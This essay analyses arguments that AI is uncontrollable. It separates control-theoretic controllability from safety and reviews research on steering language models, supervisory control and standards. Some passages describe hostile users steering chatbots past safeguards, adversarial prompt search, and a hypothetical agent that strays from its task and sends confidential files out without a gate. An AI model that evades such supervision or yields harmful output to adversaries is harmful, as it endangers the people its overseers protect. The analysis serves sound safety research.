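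The conclusion is alarming only if one also assumes that anything less than full control is unsafe. Yampolskiy makes this assumption, writing that where the survival of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He argues that people can at best hope for safer AI, not AI that is 100 per cent safe, and he considers that insufficient.

Here "full" has changed meaning. In the premise, full control means control that never fails to prevent a catastrophe. In Kalman's definition, it would mean control over every state. Neither implies the other. The thermostat reliably protected the pipes but could not steer every part of the state, while the once-a-minute system could steer every part but was unreliable because the disturbances were large. A proof that control does not cover every state therefore does not show that it is unreliable, and the demand for perfect safety does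 not make Kalman's property relevant again.

The demand for perfect safety is also doubtful. A one per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century, while a chance of one in a million each year adds up to about 0.01 per cent. Both fall short of perfect safety, so a proof that perfect safety is impossible does not show which to expect. Yampolskiy might answer that over a long enough time even a tiny risk makes disaster practically certain. This is true if the yearly risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. If it starts at one per cent and halves every year, it never reaches zero, yet the total risk over all future time is less than two per cent. Whether risk from AI would fall like this is an empirical question that no impossibility theorem settles.

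Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He describes an equilibrium in which people give up some of an AI's capability for more control, and says such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He also thinks people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. These remarks are sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety does not exist.

He sometimes uses "control" in another sense. He writes that losing control to AI does not have to threaten humanity's existence, because it may just mean that people are no longer in charge. But Kalman's definition does not cover who chooses the input, so it is even less useful for drawing conclusions about who is in charge than about harm.

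The passage on control theory therefore adds nothing to Yampolskiy's case. His case might still be sound, because his main proof uses a different argument.

### An order to disobey

That proof concerns explicit control, in which an AI follows orders literally. In the proof, someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to carry out the order. Yampolskiy was inspired by the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Kurt Gödel's proof that some statements are unprovable. His argument does not use states, inputs or reachable sets, so the objections to the control theory passage do not affect it.

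It has a similar weakness, though, because it requires control without exception. The proof shows that no agent can carry out every order that can be put into words. An AI that carried out every order except the self-contradictory ones would still count as uncontrolled, although no AI could be more obedient. The definition that Chin and colleagues propose requires only that people can reach attainable goals, so an order that nobody could carry out would not count against control.

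Yampolskiy argues more informally about the other kinds of control in the self-driving car example. Under delegated control, he argues, a superintelligence would either impose its own values or replace humanity with people who share them. He describes the two kinds in between as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control. A commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that he had addressed two extremes without supporting the claim that nothing between them could work. The commenter also complained that the arguments turned on "grossly non-central semantics", that is, unusual meanings of the key terms. That complaint is fair for the order to disobey. The argument about delegated control concerns something people do care about, but it rests on a prediction about what a superintelligence would value, not a proof.

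### A survey that separates control from safety

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, are more careful about several of these points. They accept that the "Disobey!" proof works only in "degenerate conditions" and concerns only explicit control, and they regard the other three kinds of control as open questions. They also point out that the proof applies equally to controlling a human being, or even oneself. Since people do control themselves and one another to a useful extent, they are in effect admitting that the proof does not rule out useful control.

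They define a system as any non-empty part of the universe, and say that system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's "desired subset of state space". They usually use "control" to mean output controllability, which they say is not sufficient for safety because people often make unsafe choices.

The definition and the gloss do not match. The definition requires only that A can reach the one set of states it wants, while output controllability requires that the output can reach every value. In the two rooms with equal cooling rates, suppose the owner wants a temperature difference of less than one degree. The difference shrinks by itself, so the owner gets into the desired set simply by waiting, or at least never has to fear being kept out of it. Yet the difference is not output controllable. An owner who wanted a lasting difference of 20 degrees would have control in neither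 sense. (Strictly, the definition also requires A to have some influence, which is missing when the outcome would come about anyway.)

Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety separately from control, as avoiding departure from the desired set of states. They note that safety researchers look for worst-case guarantees and model safety as a game against an ideal adversary, which is very close to preventive control. Their survey therefore already contains the distinction that matters, under the names "control" and "safety". They observe that control is not sufficient for safety, and the rooms with the thermostat show that it is not necessary either. Together, these points mean that a theorem about uncontrollability has no direct consequence for safety as they define it.

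Yet their table of impossibility theorems lists "Uncontrollability of dynamical systems" as a proven result, without qualification. Other entries do carry conditions, such as the note about degenerate conditions in the entry on the uncontrollability of AI. The entry on dynamical systems therefore looks like a theorem that such systems are uncontrollable, which is false. One of its two sources is a survey by Klamka on the controllability of dynamical systems. *Controllability of dynamical systems* (Klamka, 2008), an earlier paper with almost the same title, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for several kinds of controllability. An impossibility result exists only for systems that fail such conditions. An accurate entry would have said that *some* dynamical systems are uncontrollable and named the conditions.

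This is a labelling error, not a fallacious argument, because Brcic and Yampolskiy never infer from the entry that AI is uncontrollable. They conclude only that 100 per cent guarantees of safety are impossible but probabilistic ones are attainable, and they ask how much is enough. However, a reader who consults the table alone may take it for a list of proven obstacles to safe AI.

### Steering without seeing

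The survey also makes a mistake about control theory. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that uncontrollability of the state is the dual of unobservability, and that state controllability is therefore impossible without observability. The first claim refers to a theorem of Kalman's, but the second does not follow from it.

If the only instrument on the cart on its rail, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, is a speedometer, the cart is still controllable but not observable. Two carts that start a metre apart at the same velocity and receive the same pushes will always have the same speed readings, so the readings cannot be used to work out where the cart is. The output is y = Cx with C = (0, 1), and a system is observable exactly when the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n. Here CA = (0, 0), so the rank is 1 instead of 2.

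The cart's controllability does not depend on its instruments. In *Invariant subspaces*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on linear systems, the formula for the states that an input can reach from zero contains only A and B, while the formula for the states that the output cannot reveal contains only A and C. Replacing the speedometer changes C, which does not affect the states that pushes can reach. Gilbert also treated controllability and observability as two conditions in 1963, noting that a transfer function describes a linear system completely only if the system meets both. If controllability implied observability, he would have needed to require only controllability.

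Kalman's duality theorem connects two different systems. The system x′ = Ax + Bu is controllable exactly when a second system, with dynamics z′ = Aᵀz and output Bᵀz, is observable. The raised T means that rows and columns have changed places. To see both halves at work, transpose everything in the example of the cart, so that its sensor becomes an input and its input becomes a sensor:

z₁′ = 0

z₂′ = z₁ + u

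y = z₂

This could describe a water tank. A steady inflow z₁ raises the level z₂, and a pump u can raise or lower it. The tank is uncontrollable because no input affects the inflow, but it is observable because anyone who watches the level and knows what the pump is doing can work out the inflow. The cart, whose dual is the tank, is controllable but unobservable. Duality exchanges the two properties between the systems, but it does not make either property depend on the other within a single system.

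Brcic and Yampolskiy are right about the related point that observability is important for controlling a system. An operator who doesn't know where the cart started can use the speedometer to stop it, but cannot choose where it stops. The speedometer is enough if the danger is going too fast, but to avoid hitting a buffer, the operator also needs to know the cart's position.

Controllability in Kalman's sense does not require observability, so an AI is not uncontrollable just because nobody can read everything about its internal state from its outputs. In the everyday sense, that conclusion needs a further premise, that people have to know the hidden part of the state to prevent harm. The mistake of requiring observability would matter in a debate about AI because AI would then count as uncontrollable without any further argument.

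### A control engineer's translation

Edwin Chong wrote his remark about the "lack of controllability of machines" in 2017, as president of the IEEE Control Systems Society. He probably did not mean Kalman's property, because his next sentence, which Yampolskiy also quotes, describes the risk more specifically as "the instability (of sorts) of controllers".

In control theory, instability is not a more specific kind of uncontrollability. The system x′ = x + u with unlimited inputs is unstable but controllable, and the two rooms with equal cooling rates are stable but uncontrollable. If Chong had used both terms technically, his second sentence would have been about a different property from his first. It makes sense if he was using words familiar to his colleagues to describe machines that get out of hand. The phrase "of sorts" suggests he knew the words fit only loosely.

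*High-Assurance Control* (2017), the editor's guide to the issue of IEEE Control Systems Magazine, says Chong recommended that control theorists and engineers look more closely at the problem. He thought it at least plausible that they could help solve it, and that it was not very different in principle from textbook control problems. He was not arguing that control is impossible. His remark is an imprecise translation, but it is harmless in context and misleads only if someone quotes it as a specialist's finding that AI fails Kalman's test.

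The same issue, which also contained tributes to Kalman, described work closer to what people want from AI. One team designed a cruise controller for a driverless ground vehicle that has to keep working while an intelligent attacker tampers with it. They showed that the performance loss the attacker can cause has a limit, which grows in proportion to the noise and modelling errors. This guarantee is imperfect and does not require that the vehicle can reach every state, but it covers an adversary, which Kalman's definition leaves out.

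### Arguments that do not borrow from Kalman

Some arguments that AI is uncontrollable do not use the technical sense of the word. Haider, for example, defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence. Neither part is Kalman's property, so Haider does not switch between the technical and everyday senses here. But predictability also differs from control. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it, while a thermostat keeps a room warm through weather that nobody predicted. Total adherence is the everyday idea of getting orders carried out, with no exceptions allowed. Under a definition this strict, it is easy to show that complete control of AI is impossible, but harder to show that the control people can have is not enough.

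Remmelt Ellen, one of the two people who summarised Yampolskiy's paper, belongs to a small group that has developed ideas of the systems theorist Forrest Landry. The group's definitions appear in *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The group takes its definition of control from Brcic and Yampolskiy. It defines a fundamental limit as a limit on the capacity to reach some states over others, which sounds like Kalman's controllability. But its separate definition of safety is modest, requiring only that the surrounding conditions caused by an AI's operation stay within the range that humans need to survive.

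The group then looks for developments that are both dangerous and uncontrollable. In its terms, a process is beyond sufficient control if some of the states it explores are unsafe and also lie outside at least one fundamental limit. This avoids the usual mistake, because an unreachable state or an unsteerable quantity counts only if it is connected with harm. The group also requires more of a controller than Kalman does, namely feedback. To control a fully autonomous AI, something must detect and model the effects of the AI's operation, compare them with what was intended, and correct the difference.

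It argues, roughly, that an AI that no longer needed people would have to maintain and replace its own parts. Parts that happened to change their surroundings in ways that helped such parts survive and multiply would become more common, whether or not anyone had planned it. Computer hardware can withstand conditions that would kill people, and manufacturing it requires such conditions. The argument concludes that no feedback could detect and correct all the effects of so many parts, so the environment would become unlivable for humans over decades or centuries.

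This argument uses "control" consistently, and its conclusion is about the thing that people fear. Its weak point is the move from incomplete correction to insufficient correction. Suppose that each year new side effects add one unit of harmful change to the environment, that existing change doubles if nobody corrects it, and that the controller then removes 90 per cent of the doubled amount. The change carried over from one year to the next, d, follows

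d(t+1) = 0.1 × 2d(t) + 1

and settles at 1.25 units. The correction is never complete, but the harm stays small. If the controller removed only 40 per cent, the multiplier would be 1.2 instead of 0.2, and the harm would grow without limit. What decides the outcome is whether growth outpaces correction, and a proof that some effects always escape correction does not answer that.

Ellen and Landry can reply that the effects they mean escape detection, so the controller removes none of them. The multiplier for those effects would then be 2, however well the controller handled the rest. This is the same situation as an unsteerable mode that grows, and it would be fatal if human life depended on the growing quantity and nothing else offset the growth. The group asserts that such effects must arise because selection favours them. But people also select among AI systems while they still build, buy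 and switch them off, and the strength of each pressure would depend on engineering and economics. The argument describes a way people could lose control without establishing that they must.

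## Language models that can be steered to almost any output

Several research groups have tested language models for something close to Kalman's property, though Yampolskiy did not test any actual AI for the property itself. Passing one of these groups' tests can be a problem for a chatbot that anyone can use.

### Text as a control system

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a control system. The state is the text so far, since the model's probabilities depend on nothing else. The input is any token that someone outside adds, for example in a prompt, and the output is the last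 few tokens of the text.

This system differs from the cart on its rail in three ways. Its state gets longer at every step. Each new token comes from either the person or the model, whereas a push and the cart's own motion act together. The choice of tokens is also partly random, unless the program always picks the most likely one.

Output controllability then means that for every starting text and every target text, some prompt makes the model write the target. (Typing the target oneself doesn't count.) Taken literally, no model without chance has this property if prompts have a maximum length. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the number of prompts of at most k tokens is

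1 + V + V² + … + Vᵏ < Vᵏ⁺¹

and Vᵏ⁺¹ is the number of texts that are k + 1 tokens long. Each prompt leads to only one continuation, so there are not enough prompts to produce all of these texts. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, prove a similar limit. Such models are therefore uncontrollable in the strictest sense, but this is no cause for alarm, since almost all possible texts are gibberish. The useful question is which of the outputs that matter to someone are within reach.

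### What a hostile user could reach

In early 2023 users got a popular chatbot to write things that ordinary readers found spooky or outrageous. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could steer a bot into any state. They considered only meaningful sentences, defined as those someone could compose from pieces of text on the internet, and treated sentences with the same meaning as a single target. They call a bot controllable if, for every meaning, some prompt almost certainly leads the bot to it within a limited number of steps.

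Soatto and colleagues concluded that well-trained bots are controllable, but their conclusion depends on a postulate. They assume that a well-trained model is effectively reversible as a map from meanings to meanings, so that every meaning has some input that leads to it. They call this the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that testing it would take experiments on an unfeasible scale. Their experiments instead tested whether language models can judge complete sentences as people do. The paper therefore gives a reason to suspect that users can steer bots to any meaning, but it does not measure whether they can.

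Their discussion of safeguards doesn't depend on the postulate. They add a second input to the system:

x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), v(k)) + n(k)

Here u is the user's message in round k, v is something the designer or the bot adds (in a simple case, a standing instruction such as "be nice"), and n is the randomness in the choice of tokens. The hostile user tries to bring the bot to a toxic state in as few rounds as possible. The designer tries to delay this as long as possible while interfering little with other conversations. For the designer, the user's messages are disturbances, and the task is preventive control.

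Unlike the controller in the once-a-minute system, a safeguard can read the user's message, which is the disturbance here, before the model replies. This is not enough for perfect control, because the safeguard must also predict the message's effect, and randomness enters after it reads the message.

Soatto and colleagues warn that a filter that checks the bot's text may act too late. They suggest estimating how likely an unfinished sentence is to end in a toxic state and intervening early, much as a robot plans a path around an obstacle. They also argue that a bot that must avoid toxic states should train on toxic text as well as ordinary text, because otherwise it will recognise fewer of those states. They do not expect anyone to solve the full contest between user and designer for real chatbots without simplifying assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

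### Prompts of up to ten tokens

Later in 2023, Bhargava and colleagues measured how well prompts could steer a model, including the meaningless prompts that Soatto and colleagues had excluded. They introduced a statistical version of controllability, defined for a collection of pairs, each with a starting text and a target output. A model is *k-ε controllable* for that collection if, for a pair drawn at random, the probability that some prompt of at most k tokens leads the model from the starting text to the target is at least 1 − ε.

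The 2023 paper "What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b on passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, a computer searched for a prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the model produce a chosen target token next. In 5,000 cases the target was the token that came next in the article, and prompts of up to 10 tokens reached it at least 97 per cent of the time in every model. For 25 other passages, the targets were the 75 tokens the model rated most likely to come next, and the search reached at least 85 per cent of them.

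A third set of targets covered the whole vocabulary evenly, from the most likely token to the least likely. On Falcon-7b, the search reached only 46 per cent of these with prompts of up to 10 tokens. The unlikely tokens it reached did not need longer prompts than the likely ones, and prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The measured ε, the fraction of targets the search missed, was therefore about 0.03, 0.11 or 0.54, depending on the set of targets. The third set comes closest to Kalman's definition, which requires every target to be reachable. The true values of ε may be lower, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

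Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some targets are out of reach for one component of a model, the *self-attention* layer, where tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens, and the prompt cannot remove the starting text's contribution. That contribution has one part that points towards the desired output and another at right angles to it, which the prompt has to cancel. Roughly, if each prompt token can cancel at most an amount γ, then k tokens can cancel at most kγ, and the target is unreachable if the part at right angles is larger than that. Longer prompts can therefore reach more targets. The theorem covers a single layer, but a model has many, so it does not identify any text that a whole model cannot write.

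The experiments covered only single-token outputs. A harmful answer usually takes many tokens, so the 97 per cent figure does not show that a user could obtain one.

### Ordinary requests

Whereas Bhargava and colleagues looked for any prompt that worked, however odd, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied what happens when a person asks for the output they want. In their setting, a person and a model take turns, and a *readout* turns each reply into a measurement, such as its length or a score for how formal it is. The system is controllable on a chosen set of values if, after some number of turns, every value in the set is reachable from every starting text.

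Nobody can try every request, so Cheng and colleagues draw requests at random and record which values appear. They divide the possible values into N bins and ignore any bin that a random request hits with probability less than p. To find all the others with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

One sample misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The probability of missing at least one of the N bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the second expression. The first is needed because m samples cannot hit more than m bins. For N = 10 and δ = p = 0.05, the second expression is log(0.005) / log(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues ran this case 200 times with the model Gemma3-4B,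 and the guarantee held at least as often as the bound requires, though about 40 samples would have been enough.

The bound holds regardless of how the model works, but it covers only one starting text, and controllability requires reaching the same values from every starting text. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure from many starting texts and keep only the values that appear every time. A second theorem gives the number of starting texts needed to find, with a small error, the values reachable from at least 90 per cent of all starting texts. With their settings and 10 bins, that is about 60 starting texts, with about 200 requests each.

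In the main experiment, each of three language models had to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate program scored the story, and an automatic message told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. None of the models could reach the whole range without examples in the first request, but two could when given five. The table gives the share of values that each model could reach in this and three other tasks, always with five examples.

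| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | not all | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An odd or an even number | not all | 100% | not all |

No model did well at everything, and success at one task did not predict success at another. Gemma3-4B could reach every level of formality but could not reliably produce both odd and even numbers. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still failed, because a model fails the test if even a few starting texts lead to the wrong kind. Feedback also helped unevenly. Asked for 25.65 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B first scored 12.27, then 25.24 after one correction. Asked for 96.31 per cent, it first scored 99.72, and four messages that it was too formal never brought the score below 99.62. In other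 conversations, the corrections overshot the target.

Image generators had similar trouble. When the prompt specified a number of objects between 0 and 20, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5. FLUX-s and SDXL produced every level of colour saturation, but the level had almost nothing to do with the request (the correlation was below 0.1). Cheng and colleagues describe saturation as uncontrollable in their main text and as "theoretically controllable" in the detailed results. Both descriptions make sense because some request leads to each level, but someone who wants a particular level does not know which request to make.

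Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording. This doesn't contradict Bhargava and colleagues' high figures, because the two groups tested different inputs. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that suitable inputs existed for the extremes of formality, so the models could produce those outputs even though plain requests often missed them. Their tests also used small models. Among versions of Qwen from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones could reach more of the formality range. Without examples, though, even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not carry over to other requests, readouts or starting texts.

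### When being steerable is the danger

Suppose that a user really could drive a chatbot to any output. It would then be highly controllable in Kalman's sense. But "any output" includes the harmful ones, so its developer would have failed at preventive control. In symbols, let y(u) be the output that follows the user's input u, with all the developer's safeguards in place, and let F be the set of harmful outputs. Full controllability by the user is

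∀z ∃u: y(u) = z

and preventive control by the developer requires

∀u: y(u) ∉ F

If F contains even one output, the two lines cannot both be true, because the first also holds when z is that output. The earlier examples showed that neither property implies or excludes the other when both concern the same controller. Here, though, the user's input is the developer's disturbance, so the user and the developer cannot both succeed completely.

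A model that refuses harmful requests, whatever their wording, has a smaller reachable set by design. It fails Kalman's test for a similar reason to the system whose limited input could not push the state from 0 to 2, where the harm began. Gemma3-4B also fails the test when it misses a fifth of the requested text lengths. That is a nuisance to someone who needs text of an exact length, but it endangers no one and is not the loss of control that people fear.

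A model with a small reachable set can still be unsafe. For example, a model that answered every message with the same dangerous instructions would have only one reachable output. A model can also do harm when nobody is steering it towards harm, and a test of what users can make it do may not reveal this.

Safety therefore depends on which outputs users can reach, not on how many. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, which offers a way to measure this. Full controllability over these bins would be worrying, because it would mean that users can get unsafe output from nearly every starting text. With N = 2 and δ = p = 0.05, the bound requires only 72 samples per starting text, but the guarantee covers only bins that at least 5 per cent of requests hit. If one request in a thousand led to unsafe output, 72 samples would miss it 93 per cent of the time.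 Lowering p to one in a million would raise the number of samples to about 3.7 million. Even then, the guarantee would cover only requests drawn at random from the tested collection, and a hostile user, like Wiener's adaptive demon, does not choose at random.

### Whose inputs count

Developers can fairly object that they want models to be steerable, since they have to be able to correct the faults they find. A model that nobody could influence would be as worrying as one that anybody could. Developers can reasonably want to be able to steer a model to a wide range of outputs with their own inputs while limiting the range that everyone else can reach. We therefore learn little about a model's safety from a claim that it is controllable unless we know who can control it and with what input.

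Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, distinguish three places where an input can enter. Prompts add text, and *activation steering* changes the numbers that the model computes while it runs. Both have temporary effects. Model editing changes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and its effect lasts until someone changes them again. People who use a chatbot through a website can usually use only prompts, whereas the developer can use all three. Soatto and colleagues warn that an adversary who copied a bot's weights could take control of it.

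The review's abstract shows how easily a writer can blur the difference between people who are entitled to steer a model and everyone else. Nosrati and colleagues write that control concepts can help steer models away from undesired meanings, "improving reachability and alignment". But steering a model away from certain meanings makes those meanings harder to reach. The two aims are compatible only if reachability improves for the people entitled to steer and decreases for the rest.

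Activation steering is one input that ordinary users lack. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat the successive layers of a model as steps in time. The error at each layer is the difference between the average activations for texts with a desired quality and for texts without it. Common steering methods add a correction proportional to this error, which engineers call proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues show that this can leave a constant error. They add a second term that accumulates past errors, which removes the constant error but causes overshoot, and a third that responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces the overshoot. Many industrial controllers combine the same three terms. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, a 2026 paper, extends control-theoretic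 steering to models that produce actions.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee finer control. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompts with activation steering on increasingly specific goals. For example, a reply had to express autonomy, then express it as a self-directed choice, and finally contain the word "self-authored". On the model Gemma-2-9B, the best activation method scored 2.94 out of 4 on the loosest goals but 1.72 on the strictest, and two others fell almost to zero. Prompts stayed at around 3. Xu and colleagues use "controllable" in yet another sense, to mean how well a model follows a steering goal while still writing fluently and answering the question. Their scores don't measure whether a model can be steered to every output or kept away from harmful ones.

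Nosrati and colleagues judge that control with hard constraints and verifiable guarantees remains "largely unrealized". One of the methods they describe, LiSeCo, comes closer than most. At each layer, a simple classifier defines a region of acceptable activations, and if the activations leave it, the method makes the smallest change that brings them back. This control is preventive and comes with a proof, but the proof covers only what the classifier measures. The guarantee therefore holds even when the classifier mistakes a harmful activation for an acceptable one and the method fails to prevent the harm.

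Another approach is to design a model so that it always passes Kalman's test. Some language models, such as the Mamba family, replace self-attention with layers that have a hidden state and the same form of equations as the heated room. Nosrati and colleagues describe a variant in which the matrices of each layer have a fixed pattern. With two state variables, A has the rows (0, 1) and (−a, −b), and B is (0, 1). Then AB is (1, −b), which is independent of B whatever values training gives to a and b. When a and b are both zero, these are the matrices for the cart. The review reports that this family of designs predicts text better and trains more efficiently. But the input to these layers is the incoming text, no matter who wrote it, so passing Kalman's test gives the developer no advantage over a hostile user.

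Two people who can only write prompts can still differ in what they control. A company that offers a chatbot often writes a standing instruction, and the user then adds a message. Bhargava and colleagues note that either text can be treated as the input, with the other as the starting state. If the instruction is the input, controllability means that for any user message and any chosen output, some instruction would produce that output. If the message is the input, it means that for any instruction and any chosen output, some message would produce that output.

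A model can be controllable by both the company and the user even if the company cannot prevent harmful outputs. Suppose each chooses a digit, and the output is the last digit of their sum. Whoever knows the other's digit can produce any output, so the system is controllable by both. But if 7 is the harmful output and the company has to choose first, no choice is safe, because the user can always bring the sum to 7 or 17. To protect people, the company needs one instruction that works for every message. The experiments with ten-token prompts found a different prompt for each text, chosen after the text was known, so they did not test whether such an instruction exists.

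## What a valid argument for uncontrollable AI would need

In the digit game, the company needs to prevent one output, not reach every output. A branch of control theory deals with this kind of task. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) laid its foundations and gave "controllable" another technical sense. Unlike Kalman's, this sense concerns prevention, so an argument about losing control of AI could use it without changing the subject.

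### Events that nobody can disable

Ramadge and Wonham describe a system by the events it produces, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A *supervisor* watches these events and can disable, or prevent, some of them but not others, such as the breakdown. It cannot force any event to happen. A *specification* is a set of permitted event sequences, and it is controllable if every event that would lead out of it is one the supervisor can disable.

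Let L contain every sequence of events the system can produce, and let K contain the permitted ones. K̄ contains every sequence in K together with all its beginnings, and Σᵤ contains the events that the supervisor cannot disable. The condition, as Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), write it, is

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The left-hand side contains every possible sequence made up of a permitted beginning followed by one event the supervisor cannot disable. Each of these sequences must also be a permitted beginning. If K is not empty and includes every beginning of its sequences, a supervisor can restrict the system to exactly the sequences in K if and only if K meets this condition.

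Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. It has to keep the animals from ever being in the same room and always leave them a way back to where they started. The solution is to shut the mouse in its own room when the cat goes out, and the cat in its own room when the mouse goes out. This keeps the mouse safe even though the supervisor never chooses where either animal goes and so has far less power than Kalman's definition requires.

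The theory applies in the same way to an AI agent that writes reports and sends messages for a company. Suppose the agent has four states: off, working, straying (it has begun something outside its task) and harm (it has sent confidential files to a stranger).

| State | Event | Next state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | start | Working | Yes |
| Working | send | Working | Only with a gate |
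| Working | finish | Off | No |
| Working | stray | Straying | No |
| Straying | recover | Off | No |
| Straying | send | Harm | Only with a gate |

The company's specification permits every sequence that avoids harm. This specification is controllable if all messages pass through a gate that the supervisor can shut. Nobody can keep the agent from straying, but the supervisor can shut the gate until the agent recovers. The agent can send messages the rest of the time, so it remains useful.

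If the agent has its own internet connection and there is no gate, "send" can follow the permitted sequence "start, stray", so the specification is no longer controllable. In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge show how to find the largest controllable specification within one that fails, by removing sequences in rounds until no more need removing. The first round removes every sequence in which the agent strays, because sending could follow. The second removes every sequence in which it starts work, because straying could follow. That leaves only the sequence with no events. The most permissive rule the company can enforce is therefore never to switch the agent on, which is safe but means the agent does no work.

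The company could also require that every permitted sequence can still lead to a finished job. This requirement changes nothing if there is a gate. Without the gate, no sequence can be permitted, not even the one with no events, so no supervisor can make the agent both safe and useful. Yampolskiy's version of the AI control problem, which requires both safety and benefit, has this form. If somebody else has a copy of the agent, so that the supervisor cannot disable "start" either, no supervisor can guarantee safety, even if jobs don't have to be finished.

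These results depend on what the supervisor can see and how fast it can act. If it cannot tell when the agent strays, it must keep the gate shut whenever the agent is on, so the agent can never send anything. Ramadge and Wonham's basic model also records the order of events but not their timing, so in that model the supervisor never blocks an event too late. The calculation also needs a list of the system's states, which grows very quickly as parts are added. Two users of a shared resource, each with three states, have nine joint states, and ten have 59,049. Nobody has a comparable list for a large AI model, and the theory can only show what follows from a description of an AI that has already been worked out by other means.

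### Controllability in technical standards

Standards bodies have given "controllability" further meanings. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification, defines it as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A system has this property if it can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and can accept and carry out instructions that change its state.

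This definition combines steering a system with observing its state, which Kalman kept separate. Brcic and Yampolskiy's claim that controllability is impossible without observability is therefore true by definition under TS 8200, though it is false in Kalman's sense. TS 8200 also recommends that a system's states be meaningful to its purpose and that people be able to bring the system into each of them by defined operations. This resembles Kalman's requirement, but it applies to a short list of states that designers choose.

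TS 8200 addresses prevention by defining a *safe state* as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states count as unsafe, including those whose safety is uncertain. A system is *out of control* if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. If "leads to" covers anything that might happen next, the agent without a gate is in an unsafe state as soon as it starts work, for the same reason that Wonham and Ramadge's procedure removes that step.

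A system can meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions and still do harm. Suppose it displays its state accurately and always stops one minute after being ordered to. A controller can then intervene in its functioning, but not in time to prevent damage that takes thirty seconds.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. If a car's power steering fails and an ordinary driver can still bring the car safely to the roadside, the situation is controllable in this sense. The people involved do not have to act on the faulty part, or even on the car, since a pedestrian may be able to step out of the way.

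| Source of the definition | What is controllable | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman | A system | Some input leads from any state to any other |
| Ramadge and Wonham | A specification | No event that the supervisor cannot disable leads out of it |
| TS 8200 | An AI system | A controller can see its state and have instructions carried out |
| ISO 26262 | A hazardous situation | The people involved can react in time to avoid harm |

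An argument that AI is uncontrollable could use any of the last three senses and reach a conclusion relevant to safety. But evidence that AI is uncontrollable in one sense does not necessarily show that it is uncontrollable in another. For example, an AI that ignores its off switch fails the TS 8200 conditions, yet people may still be able to avoid harm by cutting the power.

### Twelve disturbances and three responses

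Sceptics about control also cite the *law of requisite variety*, a limit that does not depend on Kalman's property. The law, by the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, relates the number of different disturbances a controller faces to the number of different responses available to it. Chin and colleagues list requisite variety as one of the four things anyone needs to be in control.

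Suppose a disturbance leaves the hand of a clock at any of the twelve hours. The controller sees where the hand is and can turn it back by 0, 4 or 8 hours. If it leaves the hand alone at 12, 1, 2 or 3, turns it back 4 hours from 4, 5, 6 or 7, and turns it back 8 hours from 8, 9, 10 or 11, the hand always ends at 12, 1, 2 or 3.

Suppose a disturbance can move a clock's hand to any of twelve positions, and a controller can respond by turning it back by one of three amounts. The controller has to use at least one of these amounts for four or more positions, and turning the hand back by the same amount from four different positions leaves it in four different positions. So no controller can reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. In general, n disturbances and m responses leave at least n/m outcomes, provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response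 is the same.

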